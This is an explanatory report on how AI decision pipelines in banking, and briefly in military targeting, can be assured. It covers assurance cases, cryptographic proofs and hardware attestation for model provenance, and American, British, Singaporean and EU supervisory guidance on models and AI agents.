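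Developers start by describing the system, including how its AI interacts with people and other systems. They break the top claim into subclaims and decide what evidence each one needs and who will review it. They then test, repair and retest until stakeholders accept the case. Once the system is in use, they monitor it, track versions and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever an unexpected risk appears. Retraining a model counts as a modification they have to manage.

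The main argument for a single assurance case is that a vulnerable system can pass every separate review. In an example from Kapusta and colleagues, security testers look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group considers that an enemy could place a specially designed pattern in front of the camera to make the AI move the robot dangerously. The robot passes both reviews, just as each component in a composition failure meets its own specification.

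The framework is far from a usable standard. It sets no acceptable level of performance or risk, so one contractor could follow every step and accept one error in 100 decisions, while another accepted one in 10,000. It also leaves the choice of tests to developers and includes no worked case. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detail. Under the framework, a system is assured when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it, so the result depends heavily on who they are and how closely they examine the case. The framework also doesn't define a "major" change. A single out-of-date database record may determine what a missile hits, but nobody would reassess a whole targeting system because of it.

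### The 2021 banking primer

The primer by Bakkar and colleagues is a useful account of what software testers knew about pipelines before banks began to use AI agents. It gives its authors' views, not Bank of England policy. A single payment can depend on many components, some new and some 20 years old. Component testing checks that each one accepts the right inputs, produces the right outputs and rejects invalid data. Integration testing checks that they work together. Banks need both, particularly after a change. A survey by the Financial Conduct Authority had found that changes were the largest source of IT incidents at British financial firms.

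AI makes both kinds of test harder, partly because a learned model has few detailed requirements to test against. If a bank trains one large network to do a job that several components used to share, it has no intermediate results left to test. Banks also build models on top of other models. Bakkar and colleagues give the example of credit risk models built to calculate how much capital a bank must hold. The results also feed the models that estimate losses for the bank's accounts, so an improvement to the capital model can make the accounting model worse.

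The proposed remedies are mostly cautious extensions of older practice. A bank can run a new model alongside its existing rules for a long period and compare their decisions, without acting on the model's. Developers can state the range of inputs for which a model is reliable, and software can send anything outside that range to an expert. This guard is simple and fairly easy to assure. Staff can also keep making a small share of the decisions themselves, as a standard for comparison.

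However, parallel running reveals only the cases where the two systems disagree. In the payment example, the old rules might also treat an unfamiliar phone as suspicious. Both systems would then flag the same customers, and the comparison would look reassuring. The range check would not help either, since an old phone number looks as valid as a new one.

### Confirmation bias

Critics object that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. The people who write these cases usually work for the organisation that wants the system approved, and because their task is to show that the system is safe, they may look mainly for evidence that it is. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe,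 and had missed the design flaws behind the fire.

Bloomfield and Rushby responded with a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. The manifesto that introduced it, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls on writers to make each step of the argument deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the subclaims are, and to consider counterclaims explicitly. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how users of the method search for defeaters, partly by writing counter-cases to argue that the system does not meet its claim.

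Both requirements would have helped with the payment system. Multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/100 is a deductive step only if the guard performs as well on the model's errors as it did in the trial. The writers would have had to state this as a separate claim, and somebody would have had to look for evidence for it. A colleague assigned to argue that the bank blocks too many payments would have looked for customers whom both the model and the guard fail, and people with new phones are an obvious group to check first.

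The method still depends on who applies it. Writers under pressure can make a case look more rigorous than it is by raising weak counterclaims that are easy to refute. A bank would do better to have people outside the project write the counter-case and to reward them for finding serious defeaters, much as software companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. The objection is therefore a better reason to require outside review than to do without a written case, because an unwritten argument has the same biases and outsiders can't check it.

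AI can now draft assurance cases, which could make the problem worse. In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) distinguished two kinds of struggle. The first is only an obstacle, and people produce good cases despite it. The second is how they come to understand the system well enough to produce a good case and inform decision-makers. Software could usefully take over formatting, cross-references and the search for missing evidence. If it also wrote the argument, the bank might get a tidy document even though nobody had asked how the trial recruited its customers.

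## Cryptographic proof of what each stage did

The assurance case for blocking payments assumed that the vendor would report every change to its model. Cryptography can replace some such assumptions with checks. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) examined how a developer could prove what happened at each stage, from collecting data to producing an answer, while keeping the data and the model secret. They found methods for most of the stages but knew of nobody who had connected them all.

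### Hashes, signatures, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. An auditor who recorded the hash of a model's file last year can therefore tell whether today's file is identical.

A digital signature identifies who issued a file. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A credit bureau's signature on a report shows that the report came from the bureau and that nobody has altered it since.

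A commitment fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A bank can commit to a customer's income by publishing a hash of the income combined with a long random number. If the bank hashed the income alone, someone could hash every plausible income and look for a match. The bank can later reveal the income and the random number to show what it committed to, and it cannot substitute a different income.

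A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be that the model behind a certain commitment gives this customer a score of 600. In simplified form, the bank's software writes the calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications and encodes the list in two polynomials, which are equal only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d values of x. The bank commits to its polynomials, and then the auditor picks a random x and checks whether they agree there. If the degree is one million and there are 2⁶⁴ possible values of x, a false calculation passes with a probability of at most

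1,000,000 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in 18 trillion.

The software also mixes in random numbers, so the auditor learns nothing about the model from the values it sees. Many systems compute x from a hash of the commitment instead of asking the auditor for it. The bank can then produce the proof alone, and anyone can check it later. These systems need a much larger range for x, because a dishonest bank could otherwise keep changing its commitment until it got a convenient value of x.

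### From raw data to inference

Balan and colleagues divide the pipeline into stages. The table lists these stages up to inference (running the finished model). The last stage is removing a person's data from a model already trained on it.

| Stage | What a developer could prove | How far the tools go |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | A named camera, company or agency produced it | Signatures work well until somebody edits the file |
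| Selection and preparation | The developer filtered and converted the data as described | Proofs exist for only a few operations, such as filtering and sorting tables |
| Training | The model came from this data by this method | Practical for small models and for single training steps of larger ones |
| Evaluation | The model reaches a stated accuracy or fairness on test data | Practical for small and medium-sized models |
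| Inference | This model produced this output from this input | Fast for small models, usually slow for large language models |

Some cameras now sign their photographs, but cropping a photograph invalidates the signature. The editing software can sign the new version, which requires trusting that software, or it can prove that it only cropped the original. An early system took about five minutes to prove an edit to an image of 128 by 128 pixels. A later one takes under a second to prove that an edit only blacked out parts of a very high-resolution image.

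Preparation is the weakest stage because every model has its own way of selecting and converting data. A bank might have a signed payslip and a proof that its model ran correctly, but no proof that the payslip was correctly converted into a yearly income. The mistake in the bakery's loan log, a quarterly income recorded as a yearly one, could happen during that conversion.

Training and inference are also hard to connect. A proof of training shows that some model came from the data, and a proof of inference shows that some model produced the output. An auditor needs to know that it was the same model, so both proofs have to refer to the same commitment. Proof systems often round a model's numbers differently, and then the commitments don't match. The ZkAudit system does connect the two proofs. Balan and colleagues recommend linking separate proofs this way instead of building one huge proof,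 which would require the bank to prove the training again for every customer.

### A credit decision with linked proofs

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with

score = 500 + 4 × income − 6 × debts,

where income and debts are in thousands of pounds, and lends if the score is at least 580. A customer with an income of £40,000 and debts of £10,000 scores 500 + 160 − 60 = 600.

| Link | What the auditor receives | What stays secret |
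|---|---|---|
| Applicant data | A commitment to the data | The income and debts, signed by the employer and the credit bureau |
| Approved model | A commitment to the model, signed by the bank's validators | The numbers 500, 4 and −6 |
| Score | A proof that the data carry valid signatures and that this model gives them at least 580 | The exact score and every step of the calculation |
| Decision record | Both commitments, the proof, the decision and the time, signed by the bank | The customer's name |

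The auditor checks the signatures and the proof, and confirms that the same commitments appear throughout. Suppose the bank secretly used a model that subtracts 9 for every thousand pounds of debt. The customer would score 570, and the bank would decline the loan. The bank could not prove that the approved model gave a score below 580, because that model gives 600. If the bank committed to the secret model instead, the auditor would see that the validators had never signed that commitment.

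The bank can also put the hash of each record into the next one and send the latest hash to the auditor every day. If the bank then altered or deleted an old record, the hashes would no longer match. The bank could still fail to create a record, so customers should get their own copies.

Outputs can reveal a model that the proofs keep hidden. Three customers who compared their incomes, debts and exact scores could usually solve for the formula's three numbers, so the proof in the example gives only pass or fail. Most current systems also make the model's general design public. Balan and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the proofs in private and issue certificates.

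The applicant can produce the proof instead. *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework* (2025) describes a design in which a credit agency signs a score of 750, and the applicant proves to a lender that the score is above 700 without revealing the score or the underlying data.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested a proof of inference on a small neural network for credit risk, with about 7,800 parameters (the numbers set in training). A proof took 0.74 seconds to generate on a workstation and 0.15 seconds to check. The model runs in 6.7 microseconds, so generating the proof took about 110,000 times as long. Even so, nine of these workstations could prove a million decisions a day.

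A proof about an audited model does not show which model the bank runs for its customers. Requiring a proof for each real decision solves this. With less computation, the bank can instead commit to all its decisions and then prove a random sample that the auditor picks. If the bank used another model for 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### What proofs cost

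Credit models are small, but a pipeline may also contain a language model that summarises a fraud case or an intelligence file. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected published figures on the resources that proofs require for models of many sizes, and ran six proof systems themselves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a less demanding audit, which proves how well a finished model performs on text the auditor chooses, regardless of how the model was trained. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at JPMorgan, prove the whole training of an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees and is common in fraud detection.

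| Task | Model | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credit score | 7,800 parameters | 0.74 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| Each token of generated text | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34 seconds at best | Xia and colleagues |
| Reading 2,048 tokens once | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| One step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
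| Audit on 512 tokens | 0.125 to 13 billion parameters | 16 to 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |
| Complete training on 30,000 credit-card customers | 100 decision trees | 22 to 38 minutes | Melissaris and colleagues |

These times come from different hardware and security settings, so they are only roughly comparable. Times can also vary widely for the same software. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used the system behind the GPT-2 figure in the table and needed 104 seconds for 16 tokens. Much of that was fixed overhead, since going from 4 tokens to 32 made the time only about 1.8 times as long.

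Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps at four minutes each would take nearly three days on one graphics chip. The XGBoost proof is quicker, but the bank and the auditor have to exchange 61 gigabytes of data while it runs. The proof also convinces only the auditor who took part, so a regulator could not pass it on to a court.

The time needed to prove a language model's output is falling quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, because each new token needed its own proof. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. According to Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable reports 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single chip, which is fast enough for live use.

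Developers can also save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a model's calculation in about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof on the same 7-billion-parameter model. But its proof reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values.

Slow proofs can still be useful if the bank gives its answer at once and produces the proof overnight. Delayed proofs also suit military targeting, where an investigation may start weeks after a strike. If the model belongs to a vendor, only the vendor can produce the proof, because a full proof requires the model's weights. A bank would need to require the proof in its contract, but it would then have better evidence than a version log.

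### Hardware attestation

Another method needs much less computation because it replaces the mathematical proof with a signature from the computer chip. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. At start-up, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. If the approved software also checks the hash of the model file, the auditor knows which model is running.

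Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this protection slowed language models by only 1% to 3% when well configured, but by 30% to 40% with standard settings. It slowed training by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a similar slowdown of 4% to 8% on an older Nvidia chip at ETH Zurich. With hardware protection, a one-minute training step would take about 68 seconds, whereas proving it cryptographically would take almost 17 hours at the ratio for fine-tuning.

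The auditor has to trust the chip maker's design, its factories and its control of the signing keys. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have broken Intel's protected areas before, with the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks. Proof systems can have flaws too. Melissaris and colleagues found gaps in earlier ones that would have let a dishonest developer prove a false claim about how training was done. But outsiders can examine published proof software for such gaps, while few people can inspect a chip.

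Many banks would probably do better to use hardware attestation for live decisions and full proofs for audits and disputes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes attestation for a similar decision, which would let a rejected applicant or an appeals board confirm which model had assessed the proposal.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, where they came from, what they depend on and any known security flaws. *TAIBOM* (2025) traces the idea to manufacturing and its formal definition to an American government agency in 2018. Versions for AI also list the datasets and models.

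The credit model's list might name the loan records used for training, the XGBoost version and the credit bureau's data feed. If somebody later finds an error in one of these, the bank can search its lists for every affected model. After the Equifax error, for example, lenders could have identified the affected decisions quickly if Equifax had listed the version of its scoring code with each score. A zero-knowledge proof would not have helped them search, because it hides the committed values.

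However, a list doesn't show that the bank used the listed model for a particular customer. It may also be incomplete or out of date, especially if people maintain it by hand. A proof can establish which model produced the score if the list and the proof refer to the same commitment. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends including such cryptographic references to datasets, since regulated firms often can't put the data itself in the list. The proof software also needs a bill of materials, because a compromised version could accept false proofs.

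### False data and wrong decisions

A valid proof shows that a stated computation ran on stated data. The data may still be false or out of date, and the decision may still be wrong. If the loan applicant loses her job the day after her employer signs the income statement, every signature and proof in the example remains valid.

The bank could require a signature less than 30 days old and include this condition in the proof. But a recent signature does not mean that anyone has recently checked the facts. If an intelligence agency had signed its whole database every morning, the outdated record of the Minab school would still have passed as authentic.

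Uddin and colleagues encountered bad data when they built a prototype for checking whether a lending model treats racial groups alike. They trained a simple credit model on public records of American mortgage applications from 2022. The prototype was meant to prove the gap between the model's approval rates for white and nonwhite applicants without revealing the model or the applications. It split 32,768 applications into 32 batches and took about four seconds to prove each batch.

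One batch repeatedly failed to finish because a single application had an extreme ratio of loan to property value, probably a placeholder code left in the data. After the researchers capped extreme values and retrained the model, the approval gap fell from 9.1 to 6.5 percentage points, a change they attribute to that one row. They noticed the row only because it stalled the software, and a less extreme error might have led to a valid proof of a misleading figure.

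A proof also doesn't remove sampling error. Suppose the permitted gap is 5 points and the true gap is 7. In simulations by Uddin and colleagues, a test on 1,024 applications detected the violation 13% of the time, compared with 89% for a test on 32,768. A proof also can't show that 5 points is the right limit. If regulators set the limit too loosely, the result is what Uddin and colleagues call "cryptographically-verified false assurance". Similarly, a validator's signature shows that the validator approved the model, but not that they examined it properly.

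Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass a cryptographically proven audit and still perform badly on new data. Auditors therefore need test data that the developer has not seen.

The financial systems described here are prototypes that their developers tested on public datasets, not on a bank's live decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues list industry case studies as future work. The mortgage-lending prototype would also need official signing keys for bank examiners and a public registry, and American bank regulators have not set up either. None of these projects tested a military pipeline.

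## How bank supervisors check AI: from model validation to agents

A cryptographic proof can show which model a bank ran, but someone still has to decide whether that model was fit for the job. Government supervisors examine whether the bank has tested its models and can order it to improve that testing, but they rarely test the models themselves. American banks call their side of this work model risk management. They list their models, have each one checked by people who did not build it, and monitor the models in use.

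For 15 years, bank supervisors followed one document when checking models. In April 2026, three agencies replaced it with guidance that leaves out generative AI and agents. In November, one of the three gave its examiners a separate framework that covers both.

### What the 2011 guidance expected

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

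SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition covered fraud scores and formulas that predict loan defaults, but not software like Knight's order router, which produced no estimates.

Suppose a bank rates borrowers with a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. Under SR 11-7, someone independent of the scorecard's developers and users had to validate it. The validator would first assess its conceptual soundness, for instance by checking whether the bank built it from data on borrowers like its current ones. Ongoing monitoring would then check whether the applicants or the economy had changed, and whether the software still applied the formula correctly.

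The last part of validation was outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. If the scorecard gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, chance will typically move the total by about

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

A total of 260 differs from the prediction by more than four times that amount, so the scorecard probably needs adjusting. But real defaults are not independent. A recession causes many at once, so a careful validator would also check how other lenders' borrowers had fared.

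Banks also had to keep an inventory of their models and review each one at least once a year.

### An inventory entry for each component

A scorecard suits this system well because one team owns it, the formula stays the same until that team changes it, and the bank can eventually compare its scores with repayments. A single inventory entry can record the scorecard's purpose, inputs, limits and last validation.

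A fraud pipeline with two vendors is harder to list. Suppose vendor A supplies a model that scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The bank's own rules approve payments below 700, decline those above 900 and hold the rest. Vendor B supplies a language-model agent that reads the details of each held payment and releases or blocks it.

The bank handles a million legitimate payments a day. Its rules hold 2,000 of them, and the agent wrongly blocks 5% of those, or 100. Vendor A then updates its model. The new version ranks payments in the same order, but it pushes the scores of many legitimate payments just above 700. The rules now hold 10,000 legitimate payments a day, and the agent still wrongly blocks 5% of those, or 500.

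Vendor A may measure accuracy by how often a fraudulent payment scores higher than a legitimate one, and the update has not changed that. The rules work as written, and the agent's error rate is the same. An inventory could therefore list three working components while five times as many customers have their payments blocked. A validator could catch the problem by checking what share of payments at each score are fraudulent, since that share has fallen. But the bank may not repeat that check until the next scheduled review.

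The agent is also awkward to list. Its behaviour depends on vendor B's language model, the bank's prompt and the tools it can use, and the bank has to decide which changes to these make it a new model. Its output is an action, which hardly resembles a quantitative estimate.

SR 11-7 told banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when models interact or rely on the same data and assumptions. The 2026 guidance keeps this idea, but neither document gives a method for measuring aggregate risk. A pipeline of ten components gets at most ten inventory entries, and nothing in the inventory covers the 45 pairs of components.

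### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued new guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, announced the same guidance and withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

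The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring as the parts of validation, but is looser than SR 11-7 in most other respects.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that produces estimates | A "complex" method of this kind, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
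| Which banks | Banks generally, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Independence of validators | Separation from the model's developers and users | Quality of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

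Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, describes the change as a shift towards a more flexible, principles-based approach. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a comparison of the two documents by the consultancy Management Solutions, finds that the new one strengthens expectations about vendors. The Federal Reserve text says validating a vendor's product is important even though banks might not get its code or data. It also says that good practice includes understanding the product's design and development data, and checking its results in use.

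The guidance sets more rigorous oversight for models of high materiality. Materiality depends on a model's purpose and how much business relies on it. A bank may only need to identify an immaterial model and watch for changes. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete if it tells users about the limitations and considers controls such as a cap on use.

The guidance is not binding, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors therefore will not criticize a bank merely for skipping validation, but a footnote adds that they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

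In the fraud pipeline, Vendor A's score counts as a model under the guidance, but the thresholds of 700 and 900 that turn the score into a decision do not, because they are fixed rules. The guidance does not cover Vendor B's agent at all.

### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

The agencies gave a short reason for excluding generative and agentic AI, which was that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

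American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially about agents, on their own. It cites a report that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. The figure is weak evidence about banks because it covers lawsuits of every kind. It also starts from 2021, when few businesses used generative AI, so almost any later number would look like enormous growth.

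The criticism holds even without the lawsuits. Banks have decades of experience validating scorecards but very little with agents, so the exclusion removes official advice where banks need it most.

In the same footnote as the exclusion, the agencies say that a bank's existing risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance but argues that banks still have to face its risks. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, makes a similar case about supervisors in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

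SR 26-2 excludes AI agents, but banks still have a general duty to manage risk. A bank whose agent blocks 500 legitimate payments a day cannot use the exclusion as an excuse. However, the general duty doesn't specify how many times a bank must test an agent or which vendor updates require a new test. If an examiner thinks the testing was inadequate and the bank disagrees, neither has an agreed standard to cite. The agencies recognised that more work was needed and promised to request public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

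State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, were the first to publish more practical material. In September their umbrella group released questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) introduced a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. The name follows an executive order of September 2026. According to the OCC, "Super Intelligence" (SI) covers the technologies that American law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and growing capabilities. The term includes even a simple customer-service chatbot, because a system does not have to be superhuman to count. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of SI and says that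 a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework is most relevant to generative AI and agents, because SR 26-2 still covers other models. It has 16 components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to the fraud pipeline.

| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
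| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Can the agent only release or block payments, or can it also freeze accounts? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much harm does a wrong block do, and how quickly can the bank reverse it? |
| Control | Human review; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Which customer data can the agent read? |
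| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human review; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who is told when blocked payments rise? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | What happens to held payments if vendor B's service fails? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence is there that the controls still work? |

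The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. Banks may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority they have given it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. This method improves on the April definition of a model, which excludes fixed rules however much money they control. Knight's router, a set of simple rules with almost unlimited authority to trade, would rank high on these criteria.

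In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster lists other factors that a bank may consider, including whether a decision is reversible, where the system came from and what it depends on. Dependence on other components matters most for the fraud pipeline. If the bank rated each component alone, vendor B's agent would get a higher tier than vendor A's score, because the agent can block payments and the score is only a number. But a change to the score caused the extra 400 wrong blocks a day, so the bank should rate the score by what the rules and the agent do with it.

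Broad categories can also hide differences. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives the example of credit ratings in the early 2000s, when regulators and markets treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from company bonds to complicated bundles of mortgage debt. Two AI systems in the same tier could differ as much. One might make scattered mistakes that staff can correct, while the other depends on a vendor whose bad update would affect every customer at once.

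### How much of the framework is optional

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), which summarises the OCC's announcements, the framework for bank examiners creates no enforceable standards, and the agency does not expect banks to use it to assess their own systems.

The framework says that a bank's controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences grow, and that higher-risk uses "may" warrant more independent validation. A board may set a risk appetite for SI (the amount of risk it is willing to accept), but banks do not have to define a separate one. Some of the framework's firmest instructions are to examiners, who should not treat SI as a separate category of risk. The framework does say that banks should identify, measure, monitor and control the risks that SI adds to existing categories,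 such as credit risk.

Flexibility makes sense because a small bank with one chatbot doesn't need the same controls as a bank whose agents move millions of dollars, and because the OCC expects to update the framework regularly as the technology changes. Morrison Foerster also points out that banks can use the framework to learn what examiners may ask, so many will probably prepare answers. But a bank could leave the connections between its vendors unexamined without breaching the framework. An examiner would then have to show that the omission was unsafe or had led to a violation of law, which is much easier once customers have been harmed.

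### Vendors, testing, monitoring and audit

The framework places vendor risk under assurance, along with testing and audit. This makes sense for rented components, because much of a bank's evidence about them comes from the vendor. Banks may adapt the scope and frequency of validation when a model comes from outside the bank or changes continuously. Before deploying a system, and again after a material change, they may also document what it is allowed to do.

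Vendor A might not consider its update a material change, since the model ranks payments exactly as before, but the change is material for the bank. The bank's contract therefore needs to define "material change" by the effect on the bank's decisions, or require notice of every change. Abraham and Bucknall's findings on silent updates suggest that, without such a term, a bank cannot rely on vendors to tell it about updates.

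On 11 September 2026, the agencies also proposed replacing their 2023 general guidance on outside suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities. Comments were due by 16 November, but the agencies extended the deadline on 13 November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

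Liability gives a bank a reason to question its vendors but no power to make them answer. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, warns that banks are becoming accountable for decision systems that they did not design and cannot inspect. Campbell (2026) reports a related problem in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*. Regulators acknowledged that core providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency, and they proposed to supervise these companies more closely. Supervisors could demand information that a small bank lacks the leverage to obtain.

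The framework allows the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests to depend on how much the use matters. Because an agent's answers can vary from run to run, the bank could send the same 100 held payments through vendor B's agent ten times each and count how often its decision on a payment changes.

A bank may monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. It may also watch an agent's actions as they happen. In the fraud pipeline, a monitor on the agent's error rate would still show 5% after vendor A's update. The bank would also need to monitor the total number of legitimate payments blocked, which depends on the whole pipeline.

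SR 26-2 defines the role of internal auditors more clearly than that of anyone else. They generally assess whether the bank's practices for managing models are rigorous and effective, rather than repeat the validators' work. An auditor who asked for the validation files on vendor A's model and vendor B's agent might find both in order. But the auditor would also need to ask for a file on how the two work together, which many banks may not have. An assurance case for the whole pipeline could serve as that file.

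### Human review as a safeguard

The OCC framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Banks may choose how much of either to use based on the consequences of the decisions, how many there are and how easily the bank can reverse them.

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, questioned whether human approval is a good safeguard. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

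The fraud pipeline shows why they might be right. Suppose that four reviewers must approve every block the agent proposes, and that the agent correctly blocks 300 fraudulent payments a day as well as wrongly blocking 100 legitimate ones. In an eight-hour shift, the reviewers have

4 × 480 / 400 = 4.8 minutes per payment.

After vendor A's update, the agent proposes 800 blocks a day, which leaves reviewers 2.4 minutes for each, half the time they had before. This weakens the human safeguard, although nobody changed the review procedure. Reviewers also see only one payment at a time, so they cannot easily tell that wrong blocks have increased fivefold.

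A manager accountable for the total would have a reason to measure it. But accountability mostly takes effect after the harm, and a manager who cannot inspect vendor A's model may accept responsibility for it without being able to do much about it.

Human review can still be valuable because a fraud reviewer, unlike the Patriot crew, can phone the customer to get information the system lacks. If a bank reserved its four reviewers for the 100 largest or most doubtful blocks, they would have 19 minutes for each, enough time to make a call. The bank could use automatic limits and monitoring for the rest.

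### Britain, Singapore and the European Union

Britain's rules on models cover AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles (SS1/23) in May 2023, and they took effect on 17 May 2024. They apply to banks, mostly larger ones, that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than either American document because the output can be qualitative, so an agent's written judgement that a payment looks suspicious could count. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the principles to complex rules that are not models but materially affect business decisions. Banks remain responsible for models they buy and must make a senior manager accountable for the overall framework. This fits what the officials said in May about accountability.

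The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, is writing guidelines specifically for AI. It published a draft in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The draft covers generative AI and agents, and applies to all financial institutions in proportion to their size and risk. Under it, institutions should keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. MAS proposed a 12-month transition period after it issues the final version. Its guidelines are not law, but ignoring them can count against a firm when MAS assesses its risks.

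The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems by their use, and treats those that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, design it so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy. A bank that uses the system must monitor it, keep its logs, and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

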